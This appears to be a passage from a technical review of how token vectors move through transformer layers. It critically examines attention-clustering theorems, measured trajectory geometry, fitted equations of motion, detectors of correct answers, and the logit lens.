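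But both ends of this path were certain in advance. It starts from the embedding of "one", and because GPT-2 predicts "stone" correctly, the last vector has to score highly against the vector for "stone". Only the middle of the path could have been a surprise, and UMAP is least reliable there. Molina fitted the projection to 10,000 word embeddings, so it has to place an intermediate vector somewhere among them even if that vector resembles none of them. UMAP doesn't preserve lengths or angles, and Molina warns that the plot may distort the steps. He also chose the sentence because its ending is easy to predict. One such path illustrates the idea but can't show that trajectories generally behave this way.

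### Tokens as attracting particles

A separate line of work replaces the trained network with a simpler system about which one can prove theorems. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet model the tokens of a text as particles on a sphere that move under attention alone. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys the results. Depth becomes a continuous time $t$, each token $x_i$ has length 1, and it moves according to

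$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x_i}{\mathrm{d}t} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_k\rangle}}.$$

The sum is a weighted average of all the tokens' positions. The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when tokens $i$ and $j$ point in similar directions, because it depends on the inner product $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply attention concentrates, from weighting every token equally at $\beta = 0$ to putting nearly all the weight on the most similar ones when $\beta$ is large. The projection $P_x(y) = y - \langle x, y\rangle x$ removes the part of the average that points along the token and leaves the part that turns it. This keeps every token on the sphere, as if the network normalised the vector after every small step.

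Every pull is an attraction, and one number measures how far the attraction has progressed. The interaction energy is

$$E_\beta = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}.$$

It is largest when all tokens coincide. Physicists usually define energy so that it falls, but here it rises. Differentiating it along the motion gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}E_\beta}{\mathrm{d}t} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i Z_i \left\|\frac{\mathrm{d}x_i}{\mathrm{d}t}\right\|^2,$$

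where $Z_i$ is the denominator of the attention weights. No term on the right can be negative, so the energy can never fall, and it stops rising only when all the tokens stop moving.

The main theorem is that in three or more dimensions, for any $\beta \ge 0$ and almost every starting arrangement, all tokens converge to a single point. The proof first uses the energy to show that the tokens approach an arrangement in which nothing moves. There are many such arrangements, for example two groups at exactly opposite points. But every one except those with all tokens at a single point is a saddle, where some small displacement makes the tokens leave for good. The starting arrangements that lead to a saddle form a set of measure zero, so a random start avoids them with probability 1.

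If all tokens start in one hemisphere, they converge exponentially fast. This condition is easy to meet in a wide model, because $n$ random points in $n$ or more dimensions almost surely share a hemisphere. The guarantee is weaker in the limit of infinitely many tokens, which mathematicians use to describe very long texts. Rigollet cites a starting distribution on a circle that settles into several clusters when $\beta$ is large.

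Convergence to one point is nearly the opposite of refinement. Clustering describes how the vectors of different tokens move relative to each other, and neither the equation nor the energy contains a correct next word. A language model whose token vectors had all merged would make the same prediction at every position in the text. Real transformers would be useless if they followed this model to its limit, so the behavior before full convergence is more relevant.

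### Why clusters can last

Two tokens are enough to show the time scales. Let $r$ be the cosine between them. Each token gives the other the weight $1/(1 + e^{\beta(1-r)})$ and the rest to itself. The pull towards itself has no effect after the projection, and the pull towards the other raises the cosine at a rate of $1 - r^2$ times the weight. Both tokens move, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}r}{\mathrm{d}t} = \frac{2(1 - r^2)}{1 + e^{\beta(1-r)}}.$$

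For tokens at right angles ($r = 0$), the rate is 0.54 when $\beta = 1$ and only 0.013 when $\beta = 5$, because with sharper attention each token attends almost entirely to itself. Once the tokens are close, however, the gap $1 - r$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ whatever the value of $\beta$. Integrating the equation shows that the cosine takes about 1.9 units of time to rise from 0 to 0.9 with $\beta = 1$, and about 17 with $\beta = 5$. In the second case, more than 14 of those 17 units pass before the cosine reaches 0.5.

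With many tokens, the same effect produces long-lived clusters, which mathematicians call metastable. Rigollet describes what happens when the tokens start in several well-separated groups. The tokens within each group merge in a time proportional to $\beta$. The groups then stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$, until the two closest merge, then the next two, and so on. The energy stays nearly flat for long stretches and rises suddenly at each merger. The number of groups that form at first is known only for simple cases. For tokens on a line whose starting positions are drawn from a normal distribution, the expected number grows roughly like the square root of $\beta$.

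The length of the text matters too, because in a long text the many other tokens can outweigh a token's attention to itself. Suppose every pair of tokens has the same cosine $\rho$, and consider the output of one attention step before the network adds it to the stream. As the number of tokens $n$ grows, all the outputs end up pointing the same way if $\beta$ is below $\ln n/(1-\rho)$, while each token keeps its own direction if $\beta$ is above it. For 1,000 tokens with a cosine of 0.5, the boundary is at about $\beta = 13.8$. Some models for long texts multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$, which counteracts the averaging.

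The equation so far describes post-normalisation. Rigollet shows that under pre-normalisation, the same pull turns a token at a rate inversely proportional to the length of its vector, which is the continuous version of the angle formula. Once the tokens point in nearly the same direction, each vector grows by about one unit of length per unit of time. At time $t$ its length is therefore about $t$, and the gap between tokens shrinks at the rate $2/t$, so it falls like $1/t^2$ instead of $e^{-2t}$. Between $t = 10$ and $t = 20$, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4, compared with nearly 500 million under post-normalisation. Pre-normalisation therefore preserves differences between tokens over many more layers.

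### Changing the assumptions

The theorems depend on heavy simplifications. The model has no feed-forward blocks, which usually contain most of a transformer's parameters. It has one attention head, and its query, key and value matrices are the identity in every layer, whereas a real network learns different matrices for each layer. Every token can attend to every other, including later ones, which a language model's attention excludes. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, while a real network stops after a few dozen layers, possibly long before the last clusters would merge.

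Changing the value matrix alone can reverse the conclusion. If it is minus the identity, the sign of $\mathrm{d}r/\mathrm{d}t$ in the two-token example flips, and the tokens move apart until they are at opposite points. Trained value matrices can make tokens attract in some directions and repel in others, so the clustering theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. Three papers from 2026 each relax some of the assumptions.

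Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, gave each layer its own random value matrix, as engineers do before training starts. They kept the query and key matrices fixed and left out the feed-forward blocks. With the same scaling as for ResNets with independent random weights, the path again approaches a random process as the network gets deeper, but here the same noise acts on all tokens. For two tokens, with the query and key matrices combining to the identity, they proved that the tokens must end up either together or at exactly opposite points. The opposite outcome has a positive probability precisely when

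$$\cosh(2\beta) > d - 2.$$

This requires $\beta$ above 0.66 in 4 dimensions and above 4.5 in 4,096 dimensions. Opposite points are also an equilibrium of the original model, but an unstable one. In the noisy model, they can be stable partly because the tokens share the noise. When two tokens are opposite, their attention outputs are also opposite, so the shared random matrix moves them by equal and opposite amounts and they stay opposite.

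In simulations with 4 to 10 dimensions, the opposite outcome became common close to the predicted boundary. It also occurred with more than two tokens, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. Fedorov and colleagues then combined the ordinary attraction with a simpler noise of strength $\varepsilon$, which multiplies each layer's attention output by a random number. Two tokens merge with certainty if $\varepsilon^2 < 2e^{-\beta}$ and end up opposite with certainty if $\varepsilon^2 > 2e^{-\beta}$. The critical strength is 0.86 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.12 for $\beta = 5$, because a larger $\beta$ sharpens attention and weakens the attraction between distant tokens, so less noise is needed to overcome it.

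Randomness thus undermines the prediction that all tokens gather at a single point, though tokens at two opposite points still lie on one line and have lost nearly all their differences. It also weakens the case for long-lived clusters. The team saw no evidence of them in the noisy system, and for large $\beta$ the tokens reached their final arrangement much faster than without noise. To show that randomness matters in practice, the team trained 128-layer attention-only networks on CIFAR-10. Networks whose value matrices started out random and independent were more accurate than those whose value matrices all started as the identity. This supports studying random matrices, but it doesn't show that tokens gathering at opposite points caused the improvement.

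The energy argument is harder to make with several heads. Pendharkar (2026), in *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head its own energy and proved that the sum never falls if the matrix each head uses to compare tokens is symmetric and equal to its value matrix. The sum also keeps rising if the two matrices differ slightly, but how much they can differ depends on how fast the tokens are moving. Training adjusts the two matrices separately, so nothing makes them equal in a trained head.

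Even under these conditions, the energy of a single head can fall. Suppose one head pulls a token to the right with strength 2, another pulls it upwards with strength 1, and the token lies halfway between the two directions. Because the token can only move around the sphere, it turns towards the stronger pull and away from the weaker one. The heads therefore interfere even though their pulls are at right angles. Pendharkar leaves open whether all tokens still merge with several heads, because the single-head argument doesn't extend to that case.

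Training changes the token dynamics more than either of these. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds a simple feed-forward block to every layer and trains only those blocks. Attention uses the same symmetric matrix in every layer, and each token also receives a little independent noise. Training minimises a loss that depends on the tokens' final arrangement, plus a penalty on the size of the feed-forward weights.

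They first studied a single step of gradient descent, starting from tokens that have already clustered. If a feed-forward block in an early layer pushes the tokens out of the cluster, attention pulls them back before the last layer, so the push hardly affects the loss. Attention has too few layers left to reverse a push near the end, so the gradient is exponentially larger in the last layers. After one training step, the tokens leave the cluster in those layers, unless the clustered arrangement already suits the loss.

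For a fully optimised network, Isobe and colleagues measured the distance from the clustered state by the gap $\Delta_t$ between the energy and its best possible value. They proved that

$$\Delta_t \le C\left(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\right),$$

where $T$ is the total depth and the constants $C$ and $a$ don't depend on it. Both terms are tiny in the middle of a deep network. The tokens can be far from the clustered state only near the input and near the output, and these two regions don't get wider as the network gets deeper. The penalty explains the pattern. Attention clusters the tokens for free, and moving them anywhere else costs weight, so the cheapest solution is to wait and pay for the movement only at the end. Control theorists call such a path a turnpike, after the long journey that is quickest by motorway even with a detour at each end.

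However, the inequality is an upper bound, so it allows a departure near the output but doesn't prove that one happens. The evidence for a departure comes from the single gradient step and from simulations of 64 particles, mostly on a circle and with a known target. The complete pattern appeared in all 20 runs at the standard setting. It also appeared without noise and at several depths, but strong noise degraded the clustering and the plateau. The theorem assumes that the tokens start with some bias towards a cluster and that the loss can vary only a little relative to the penalty. The team did not measure any pretrained models and does not claim that its results explain them.

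The result still matters for iterative refinement because it describes an optimally trained residual network that doesn't refine its answer layer by layer. Most of its layers leave the tokens where they are, and the last few move them to where the loss is low. If a real language model worked this way, the prediction decoded from each layer would barely improve until the last few layers, then improve sharply.

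### Looking for clusters in trained models

Rigollet gives one piece of evidence from a trained network, ALBERT XLarge v2. This language model applies the same layer repeatedly, which makes it unusually close to the theory. Histograms of the cosines between all pairs of token vectors, at the start and after 5, 30 and 48 applications of the layer, show more and more pairs with cosines near 1.

*Part 1*, the first post in a series on the LessWrong forum, reports a broader test on seven models: four sizes of GPT-2 with 12 to 48 layers, BERT-base, and two sizes of ALBERT. The prompts include English prose of 23 to 489 tokens, source code, mathematical notation and text in another language. After each layer, the test divides every token vector by its length and computes the cosines between all pairs. It measures the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.9, estimates how many dimensions the vectors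 effectively occupy, and runs an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without a preset number of clusters.

In every model, the share of close pairs rose with depth. It reached almost 1 in ALBERT-base, where the vectors effectively occupied about 1.4 dimensions, and 0.87 to 0.97 in the smallest GPT-2 on long prompts. In ALBERT-xlarge, it was still below about 0.30 after 48 applications of the layer. The collapse in ALBERT-base took about 24 applications, but that model normally uses only 12, so the later readings don't show how it behaves in normal use.

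Tokens can also have high cosine similarity without forming clusters. Suppose all vectors share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 3, orthogonal to everything else. Any two vectors then have a cosine of $100/109$, or about 0.92, but every token is equally close to all the others. *Part 1* subtracts the average vector before one of its comparisons between layers, but not before counting close pairs, so a shared component could account for part of the rise.

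The evidence that clusters last is weaker. For a Wikipedia paragraph in ALBERT-base, the test tracked about 287 clusters over 48 applications and counted about 57 mergers. Clusters lasted only about 5 applications on average, and the longest-lived lasted about 27. The main test for a plateau requires the share of close pairs to change by less than 10% of its average over at least three consecutive readings. Any slowly changing curve will pass this test somewhere, and even a stretch with no close pairs passes. The theory also claims, more specifically, that clusters form much faster than they merge. The post's original measure of this gave contradictory results because it compared different inputs, and the results from a corrected measure are still missing.

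The results disagree most clearly with the theory about the energy. In the idealised model, the energy can't fall. In the networks tested, it rose from the first layer to the last, but in every model and for every prompt it fell after at least one layer, so some tokens must have moved apart. The test used four values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5. It was meant to count only drops of more than 0.1%, which excludes rounding errors, but a full rerun with this threshold is still pending.

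This rules out pure attraction as a complete description of these networks, which is unsurprising given how much the model leaves out. *Part 1* suggests that repulsive directions in the value matrices may be the cause. But the test compares the stream before and after whole layers, so the feed-forward blocks could equally be responsible. Measuring the energy after the attention block and again after the feed-forward block would help to decide between these explanations.

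The post also claims that the slower merging in the wider ALBERT refutes a prediction that tokens merge faster in higher dimensions. The general clustering theorem in Rigollet's survey guarantees convergence in any dimension from three upwards but gives no speed, so it makes no such prediction. The post proposes instead that the value matrix's largest eigenvalue by magnitude sets the speed. To support this, it estimates from the formula $\log(0.9)/\log(1.278)$ that ALBERT-xlarge would need about 75 applications to cluster, but that formula equals about $-0.4$.

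We also don't know whether training causes the clustering. The summary of *Part 1* states that an untrained ALBERT showed no clusters, but the conclusion lists that control as a result still to come. In the theory, tokens cluster without training, and Fedorov and colleagues found that random value matrices drive tokens together or to opposite points. Without a completed control, the rise in cosines could come from the architecture, training, or both.

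## The measured shape of token trajectories

Researchers record a trajectory by running a text through a trained model and saving one position's vector after every layer, without changing the computation. They have used these recordings to measure how long the vectors are, how far they turn and how straight the path is, and some have fitted equations to the motion. The results bear mainly on the claim that layers take small steps in a stable coordinate system.

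### Longer steps, smaller turns

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each passage before every attention and feed-forward block, which gives 64 vectors per passage. They then computed the length of each update, which they call velocity, and the cosine between successive vectors.

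The updates had roughly the same length in the early layers and became longer in the last third of the network, but successive stream vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions. Both can happen because the stream also grows with depth, so a longer update can turn it by a smaller angle. If an update at right angles to the stream doubles in length from 10 to 20 while the stream grows from 50 to 200, the turn shrinks from 11.3 to 5.7 degrees.

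Fernando and Guitchounts also correlated the value of each of the 4,096 coordinates at one point in the network with its value at the next, across all passages. For most coordinates the correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They found this surprising because nothing in the architecture gives a single coordinate a meaning of its own. But much of the correlation is expected, because a coordinate's new value is its old value plus an update. If the update is uncorrelated with the old value and its standard deviation across passages is $q$ times as large, the correlation between old and new values is $1/\sqrt{1+q^2}$. For $q = 0.75$ this is 0.8, so even quite large updates leave a strong correlation. The same holds in any rotated set of coordinates.

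Small turns are not evidence of training either, since untrained networks turned less than trained ones in one study. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured the cosine between successive layers in three small models. In GPT-2 it was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers (turns of 57 to 70 degrees), 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half (32 to 46 degrees) and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter (46 to 53 degrees). In untrained copies with random weights, the cosine stayed above 0.92 in every layer (turns of at most 23 degrees).

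A few very large coordinates can also distort a cosine. Suppose one coordinate has the value 100 in every layer, and all the others together have length 20. If a layer replaced those other coordinates with a perpendicular vector of the same length, the cosine would still be 0.96. Conversely, if the large coordinate jumped from 0 to 100 within one layer and nothing else changed, the cosine would be only 0.2. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that large components that persist from layer to layer often dominate the stream. If so, the cosine can stay high even when most coordinates change completely. Repeating the measurement without the largest coordinates would show how much the result depends on them.

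### Curvature and convergence

Curvature describes how sharply a path bends. Pandey and colleagues define it as the angle between one update and the next. A straight path has an angle of zero. If the updates are unrelated, the angle is close to 90 degrees, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Pandey and colleagues tested 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens. For prompts that require several steps of reasoning, the average angle was 41 to 48 degrees, depending on the model. For small variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat", it was 15 to 18 degrees, and analogies fell in between. The path was also longest for the reasoning prompts and shortest for the variations in wording. With random weights, the differences in curvature between kinds of prompt almost disappeared. They suggest that curvature indicates how much computation a task requires.

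However, most of these paths are averages over many tokens. For longer prompts, the team averaged the vectors of all the tokens at each layer, while for single-word concepts it used the vector of the word itself. Averaging straightens a path because the parts of the updates that are unrelated across tokens mostly cancel. Suppose each token's update has a part of length 1 that is the same for all tokens and layers, and a part of length 3 that is unrelated to everything else. The angle between consecutive updates is then 84 degrees for a single token, 58 degrees for the average of ten tokens, and 23 degrees for the average of a hundred. An angle of 40 degrees for an averaged path is therefore compatible with much sharper turns in the paths of the individual tokens. The kinds of prompt also differ in wording and length, so we can't attribute the differences in curvature to reasoning alone.

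Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, measured the paths of individual tokens through two models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the paths bend even on neutral prompts. Manson defines the length of each movement as the size of the change in logits it would cause if the unembedding were applied to it directly, so a movement that changes no logits has zero length. This measure suits questions about predictions, but it omits the final normalisation and what a vector supplies to later positions through attention.

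Pandey and colleagues also tested whether prompts about related things come together. They rescaled all vectors to length 1, then subtracted the average distance between prompts from the same category (animals, vehicles or emotions) from the average distance between prompts from different categories. The difference was near zero in the early layers and reached 0.41 to 0.58 later. With shuffled category labels, it peaked at 0.02 to 0.03. The team interprets the rise as attraction towards shared regions. But the difference also rises if the categories move apart while the prompts within each stay as scattered as before. Even if prompts about animals do gather, each may not be getting closer to the right next word.

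The same paper reports that the two meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank" separate gradually with depth, by a factor of about 5 to 6 overall. The plot's caption refers to "mock data" and gives a different factor from the main text, so the result needs an independent check.

### Dimension and recovery from a push

A path with a few dozen points has too few to spread across all the dimensions of a space with thousands, but the recordings of many texts together could. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how many dimensions such a cloud of points mainly occupies. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Fernando and Guitchounts applied it to all their recordings at once and found that it took fewer directions to account for the same share of the variation in the later layers than in the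 early ones.

Part of this difference may come from the growth of the stream. They pooled all layers without rescaling them, and a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much to the variation. The first directions therefore fit the late layers best, whatever the early layers look like. Rescaling doesn't fully remove the problem. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend Its Own Density*, gave every layer of a small model the same overall size before the analysis. Sixteen directions then covered 83% of the pooled variation, but only 12% of the variation among the vectors at the start of the network and 52% at its end. So a plot in two or three dimensions can show a smooth curve while leaving out most of the variation in the early layers.

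Fernando and Guitchounts used the first two PCA directions for an experiment. They took one sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", and replaced its vector at a chosen layer with points from a grid in that plane. Then they followed the path through the next few layers. After a replacement at layer 7, 15 or 23 of 32, the path tended to move back towards its normal course. After a replacement at the first or last layer it often ended far away. (The paper's abstract credits this recovery to the lower layers, but the middle ones recovered best.)

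A displacement stays in the stream unless later updates cancel it, so a return to the original path suggests the self-repair that the refinement account predicts. But the evidence comes from one sentence and covers two of 4,096 dimensions. Each replacement also erased everything in the vector outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts compared positions in the plane rather than predictions, so the trajectory could have returned to its path in the plane while the model still predicted the wrong word.

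### Fitting an equation of motion

If layers move vectors in a regular way, a simple formula should predict the next vector from the current one. The usual form is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l(h_l) + \text{noise},$$

where the drift $a_l$ is the average update for a vector at a given place. The noise stands for everything the drift fails to predict. A model contains no such randomness when it processes a fixed text. The updates only look random because the formula omits the other tokens and simplifies the blocks.

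Quemy describes an earlier fit by Sarfati, Liu, Boullé and Earls in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025). They followed one path per prompt and assumed a linear drift, which rotates and stretches the whole cloud of vectors, plus noise of equal strength in all directions. The resulting equation can generate artificial paths that can be used in place of real ones. Because they assumed linearity, the fit can't show whether the layers are linear.

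Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, made the stronger assumption that one matrix can predict the step at every depth. They fitted such a matrix for each of 57 school and university subjects, using 100 exam questions per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted vector differed from the real one by 18% of its length on average. Their score for variance explained was about 0.99 for most middle layers. They concluded that the layers are nearly linear except at the input and output.

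The score is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures how well the matrix predicts the whole vector, most of which the layer simply passes on. On five of the subjects, Kayal and Dashti compared the matrix with a prediction that nothing changes at all. That prediction had an error of 24.5%, and the matrix had 19.0%. The error of the no-change prediction is the relative length of the update itself, so the matrix accounts for roughly

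$$1 - \left(\frac{0.190}{0.245}\right)^2 \approx 0.40$$

of the update's squared length. Any large component that stays the same from layer to layer raises the score further. The comparison with a nonlinear method doesn't settle the matter either, because its error was at least 64%, much worse than predicting no change.

The poor fit at the first layer, where the score was slightly below zero, also has a simpler explanation than nonlinearity. A single matrix for the whole network fits poorly wherever one layer behaves differently from the rest, even if that layer is perfectly linear. Each layer has its own weights, so *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a token's path through the layers non-autonomous, meaning that the rule of motion changes from layer to layer. When Quemy fitted a separate linear map to each layer of another model, the first layer's map explained 73% of the variation in that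 layer's updates, measured in 16 dimensions.

### Twenty-five thousand average paths

Quemy's analysis is the most thorough of these fits, but it describes average paths rather than the path of any one token. For each word piece, Quemy collects all the positions in a set of texts where that word piece comes next, and averages their vectors at each layer. In "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog", the path for "dog" is the average of the paths at "the" and "her". It starts at the average embedding of "the" and "her" and ends at the average vector from which the model predicts "dog".

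Averaging each word piece's path over its occurrences in 25,000 Wikipedia articles gave 25,268 paths for Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model. Each path has 13 points in 768 dimensions. The averages for rare word pieces are unreliable. For a word piece that occurs five times, the minimum, the error is about 40% of the typical distance between different word pieces' paths. For those that occur more than a thousand times, it is 2%.

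Quemy projected the paths onto 16 PCA directions and fitted two kinds of drift for each layer. An affine drift is a matrix plus a fixed offset, and a quadratic drift adds the products of all pairs of coordinates. On word pieces left out of the fit, the quadratic drift predicted the updates better at all 12 transitions, explaining a median of 83% of the variation, against 69% for the affine drift. It also predicted the updates better at all 24 transitions in the larger Pythia-410M.

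Most of the advantage comes from the projection, rather than from the layers bending space. Suppose points $(x, y)$ lie on the curve $y = x^2$ and a layer adds $y$ to $x$, which is a linear step. If we can see only $x$, the layer appears to add $x^2$, which is quadratic. If $x$ and $y$ were jointly normal instead, the best guess of $y$ from $x$ would be a straight line, and the step would look affine even in projection.

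Quemy tested this explanation with artificial updates that were affine in all 768 dimensions. When Quemy applied them to the real token vectors, the quadratic drift again won all 12 transitions in 16 dimensions, with 88% of its original advantage. When Quemy applied them to a normally distributed cloud with the same mean and spread, the quadratic drift won none. The cloud of token vectors is bent, and projecting it into fewer dimensions makes a nearly affine motion look curved.

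In all 768 dimensions, only about 3% of the motion of the average paths was non-affine, but averaging can hide non-affine motion. When Quemy ran the same test on 64,000 vectors from single positions, the non-affine share ranged from 2% to 25% depending on the layer, with a median of 17%. Suppose a block adds $+1$ when some feature is positive and $-1$ when it is negative, and the feature varies from context to context with a standard deviation of 1. For words whose feature averages 0.1, the mean update is about 0.08, and for words whose feature averages 0.2, it is about 0.16. The mean update grows roughly in proportion to the feature's average, even though each individual update is either $+1$ or $-1$.

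So a linear map is a good summary of how average vectors move, but a poorer one of what a layer does to a particular token. Neither result is direct evidence for or against refinement, because a linear map can send vectors anywhere, and a block that corrects errors may have to be nonlinear to respond differently in different contexts.

Quemy also tried to generate complete paths by starting from real vectors and applying the fitted drift and noise 12 times. The artificial paths stayed too close together, with about half the real spread in the middle of the network. When each path instead kept the deviations of one real word from layer to layer, the spread was nearly correct except at the last step. The equation's noise is therefore partly a stable property of each word, which formulas with independent noise at every layer leave out.

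### Does the motion run downhill?

Popular accounts often compare a token vector to a ball that rolls down a landscape and comes to rest at the answer. Quemy tested two versions of this idea.

In the first version, vectors move towards regions where many other vectors already lie. If $p(h)$ is the density of vectors at a place $h$, the drift would be

$$a(h) = D(h)\,\nabla \log p(h),$$

where $\nabla \log p$ points towards higher density. The matrix $D$ allows faster motion in some directions than in others, but it can't reverse the motion, so every update would have to point at least partly towards higher density. Only 48% of the measured updates did. When Quemy paired each update with the density around a different word, the figure was 49%, so the real value is no better than chance. The method does detect such motion where it exists, because in artificial data that obeyed the equation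 it found the right sign for every point.

Most of each update is a shift that all words share, and Quemy checked whether this shift could hide a smaller movement towards dense regions. Removing it didn't change the result, and neither did using vectors from single positions instead of averages. At least in these two small models, token vectors don't gather where other token vectors already are. The result doesn't directly contradict the clustering theorems, because those concern tokens in the same text that attract each other, while Quemy compares words from the whole vocabulary.

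This result doesn't refute refinement either. If each of the 25,268 words moved steadily towards its own destination, the words would spread out and most would leave the dense regions. In the theory of Jastrzębski and colleagues, the landscape is the loss, which depends on the correct next token and so differs between positions. Testing for a single landscape shared by all words therefore can't rule out their theory.

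The second version allows any landscape. Quemy looked for the height function whose slope best matches the drift at each layer. This slope recovered 55% to 96% of what the quadratic drift explained, depending on the layer, and the rest was rotation. A field that moves every point in a circle around a centre has no landscape, because a point can't go downhill all the way round and return to its starting height. Rotation also keeps a point's distance from the centre constant, so it doesn't bring the point closer to a target there.

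These percentages are uncertain because a motion with no rotation in the full 768 dimensions appeared to contain 1% to 23% rotation after Quemy projected it onto 16 dimensions. But an artificial motion that kept only the linear part of the real one had nearly as much rotation as the original, up to 42%, so projection doesn't account for the largest values.

The part of the motion that does follow a slope need not lead to a target. For example, if every vector moves away from the centre in proportion to its distance, the motion follows a slope perfectly, but the landscape has no bottom. Quemy also fitted a new landscape for each layer, so a step downhill at one layer may be uphill on the next layer's landscape. When ranked by how closely they point in the average direction, the words largely kept their order from start to end, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Quemy concludes that token vectors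 "do not slide down a landscape into their predictions". The evidence supports this for a single landscape common to all words. Testing whether each vector gets closer to its own prediction requires a decoder, because the shape of the path doesn't show where it should lead.

### Correct answers and the shape of the path

If the shape of a token's path reflects the computation, correct and incorrect answers might produce paths with different shapes. Damirchi and colleagues tested this by giving a model a question with a possible answer and recording the path of every token. They first tried to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using simple quantities such as the length of the updates, the change in that length from layer to layer, and curvature. In Llama 3.1 8B, update length was the most useful of these, but it didn't work consistently across tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, all of these quantities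 did worse than the model's own probabilities on most tests.

They then trained a small network, an LSTM, to read the complete sequence of updates and predict whether the answer was correct. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other question sets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer's vectors. However, much of this lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the network reached a surprising 96.9%, although the version trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 8.8 points to about 4.

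Damirchi and colleagues argue that updates work better than vectors because subtracting one layer's vector from the next removes whatever stays constant, such as the identity of the word. Their comparison only partly supports this. With vectors as input instead of updates, the same LSTM did better on unseen questions after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about equally well after training on an easier version of that set, and clearly worse after training on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). The two inputs also contain nearly the same information, because the stream is a sum and adding up the updates gives each later vector minus the starting vector. Subtraction therefore changes how easily the LSTM can use the information more than it changes the information itself.

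The order of the updates also seems to matter, since a network given the same updates as an unordered collection scored lower, averaging 73.2% on unseen questions. But this network also lacked information about which layer or token each update came from, so its lower score doesn't prove that the path has a meaningful shape over time.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that motion alone doesn't determine the computation, because the same update can have different effects at different positions. For example, adding 1 erases a feature whose value is $-1$ but doubles one whose value is 1. A reader that receives one update at a time has to keep track of the position to tell these cases apart. The team therefore also gave its detector some information about position. One part of the detector identifies which of 128 learned regions contains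 the vector at the end of the answer. Another uses the direction, but not the length, of the vectors in six middle-to-late layers.

The team trained each detector on one of six question sets and tested it on others. The detector had to choose the correct answer from all the options. Adding position to the updates raised the average score by 7 to 12 points, and making the updates-only detector four times as wide didn't close the gap. When trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the updates-only detector scored 62.2% in this team's rerun, compared with 82.2% in the original paper, *Truth as a Trajectory*. A linear probe scored 68.6% to 69.0%. The two papers may score answers differently, so the lower result isn't necessarily a failed replication. When tested on other question sets, the updates-only detector still outscored the probe for five of the six training sets.

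Success at this task doesn't show that the model refines its answer. The detectors learn from labelled examples, so they can use any regular difference between the paths of correct and incorrect answers, whether or not the model uses it. In Kayal and Dashti's work, the main directions of one subject's matrix resemble those of related subjects' matrices. For 72% of subjects, the closest match was in the same broad category, compared with 24% by chance. But they didn't compare this result with one based on the average position of each subject's vectors, which might identify the subject equally well. In both cases, the information may come from the vectors' positions rather than their movement.

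## Predictions decoded from intermediate layers

Researchers test whether the prediction improves with depth by converting the vector after each layer into probabilities for the next token. Most of the evidence comes from two decoders, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which can give opposite impressions of the same vectors.

### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020 while studying GPT-2. The additive formula makes it easy to define. From any layer $l$ onwards, the model computes its logits as

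$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything at this position. The lens has no parameters of its own, so it needs no training.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three words, with the unembedding vectors $(1,0)$ for "one", $(0,1)$ for "stone" and $(-1,0)$ for "bird". RMSNorm gives every vector the length $\sqrt2$, so only the angle matters. Suppose also that the vector at the final token of "To kill two birds with one" turns from the "one" direction toward "stone", reaching 10 degrees after an early layer, 45 degrees after a middle layer and 80 degrees after the last. At 10 degrees the vector is $(1.39, 0.25)$ and the three logits are 1.39,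 0.25 and $-1.39$, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.73 for "one", 0.23 for "stone" and 0.04 for "bird". At 45 degrees, "one" and "stone" tie at 0.47. At 80 degrees, "stone" leads with 0.66. The KL divergence from the final prediction falls from 0.83 bits to 0.22 and then to zero, consistent with the claim that the prediction improves from layer to layer.

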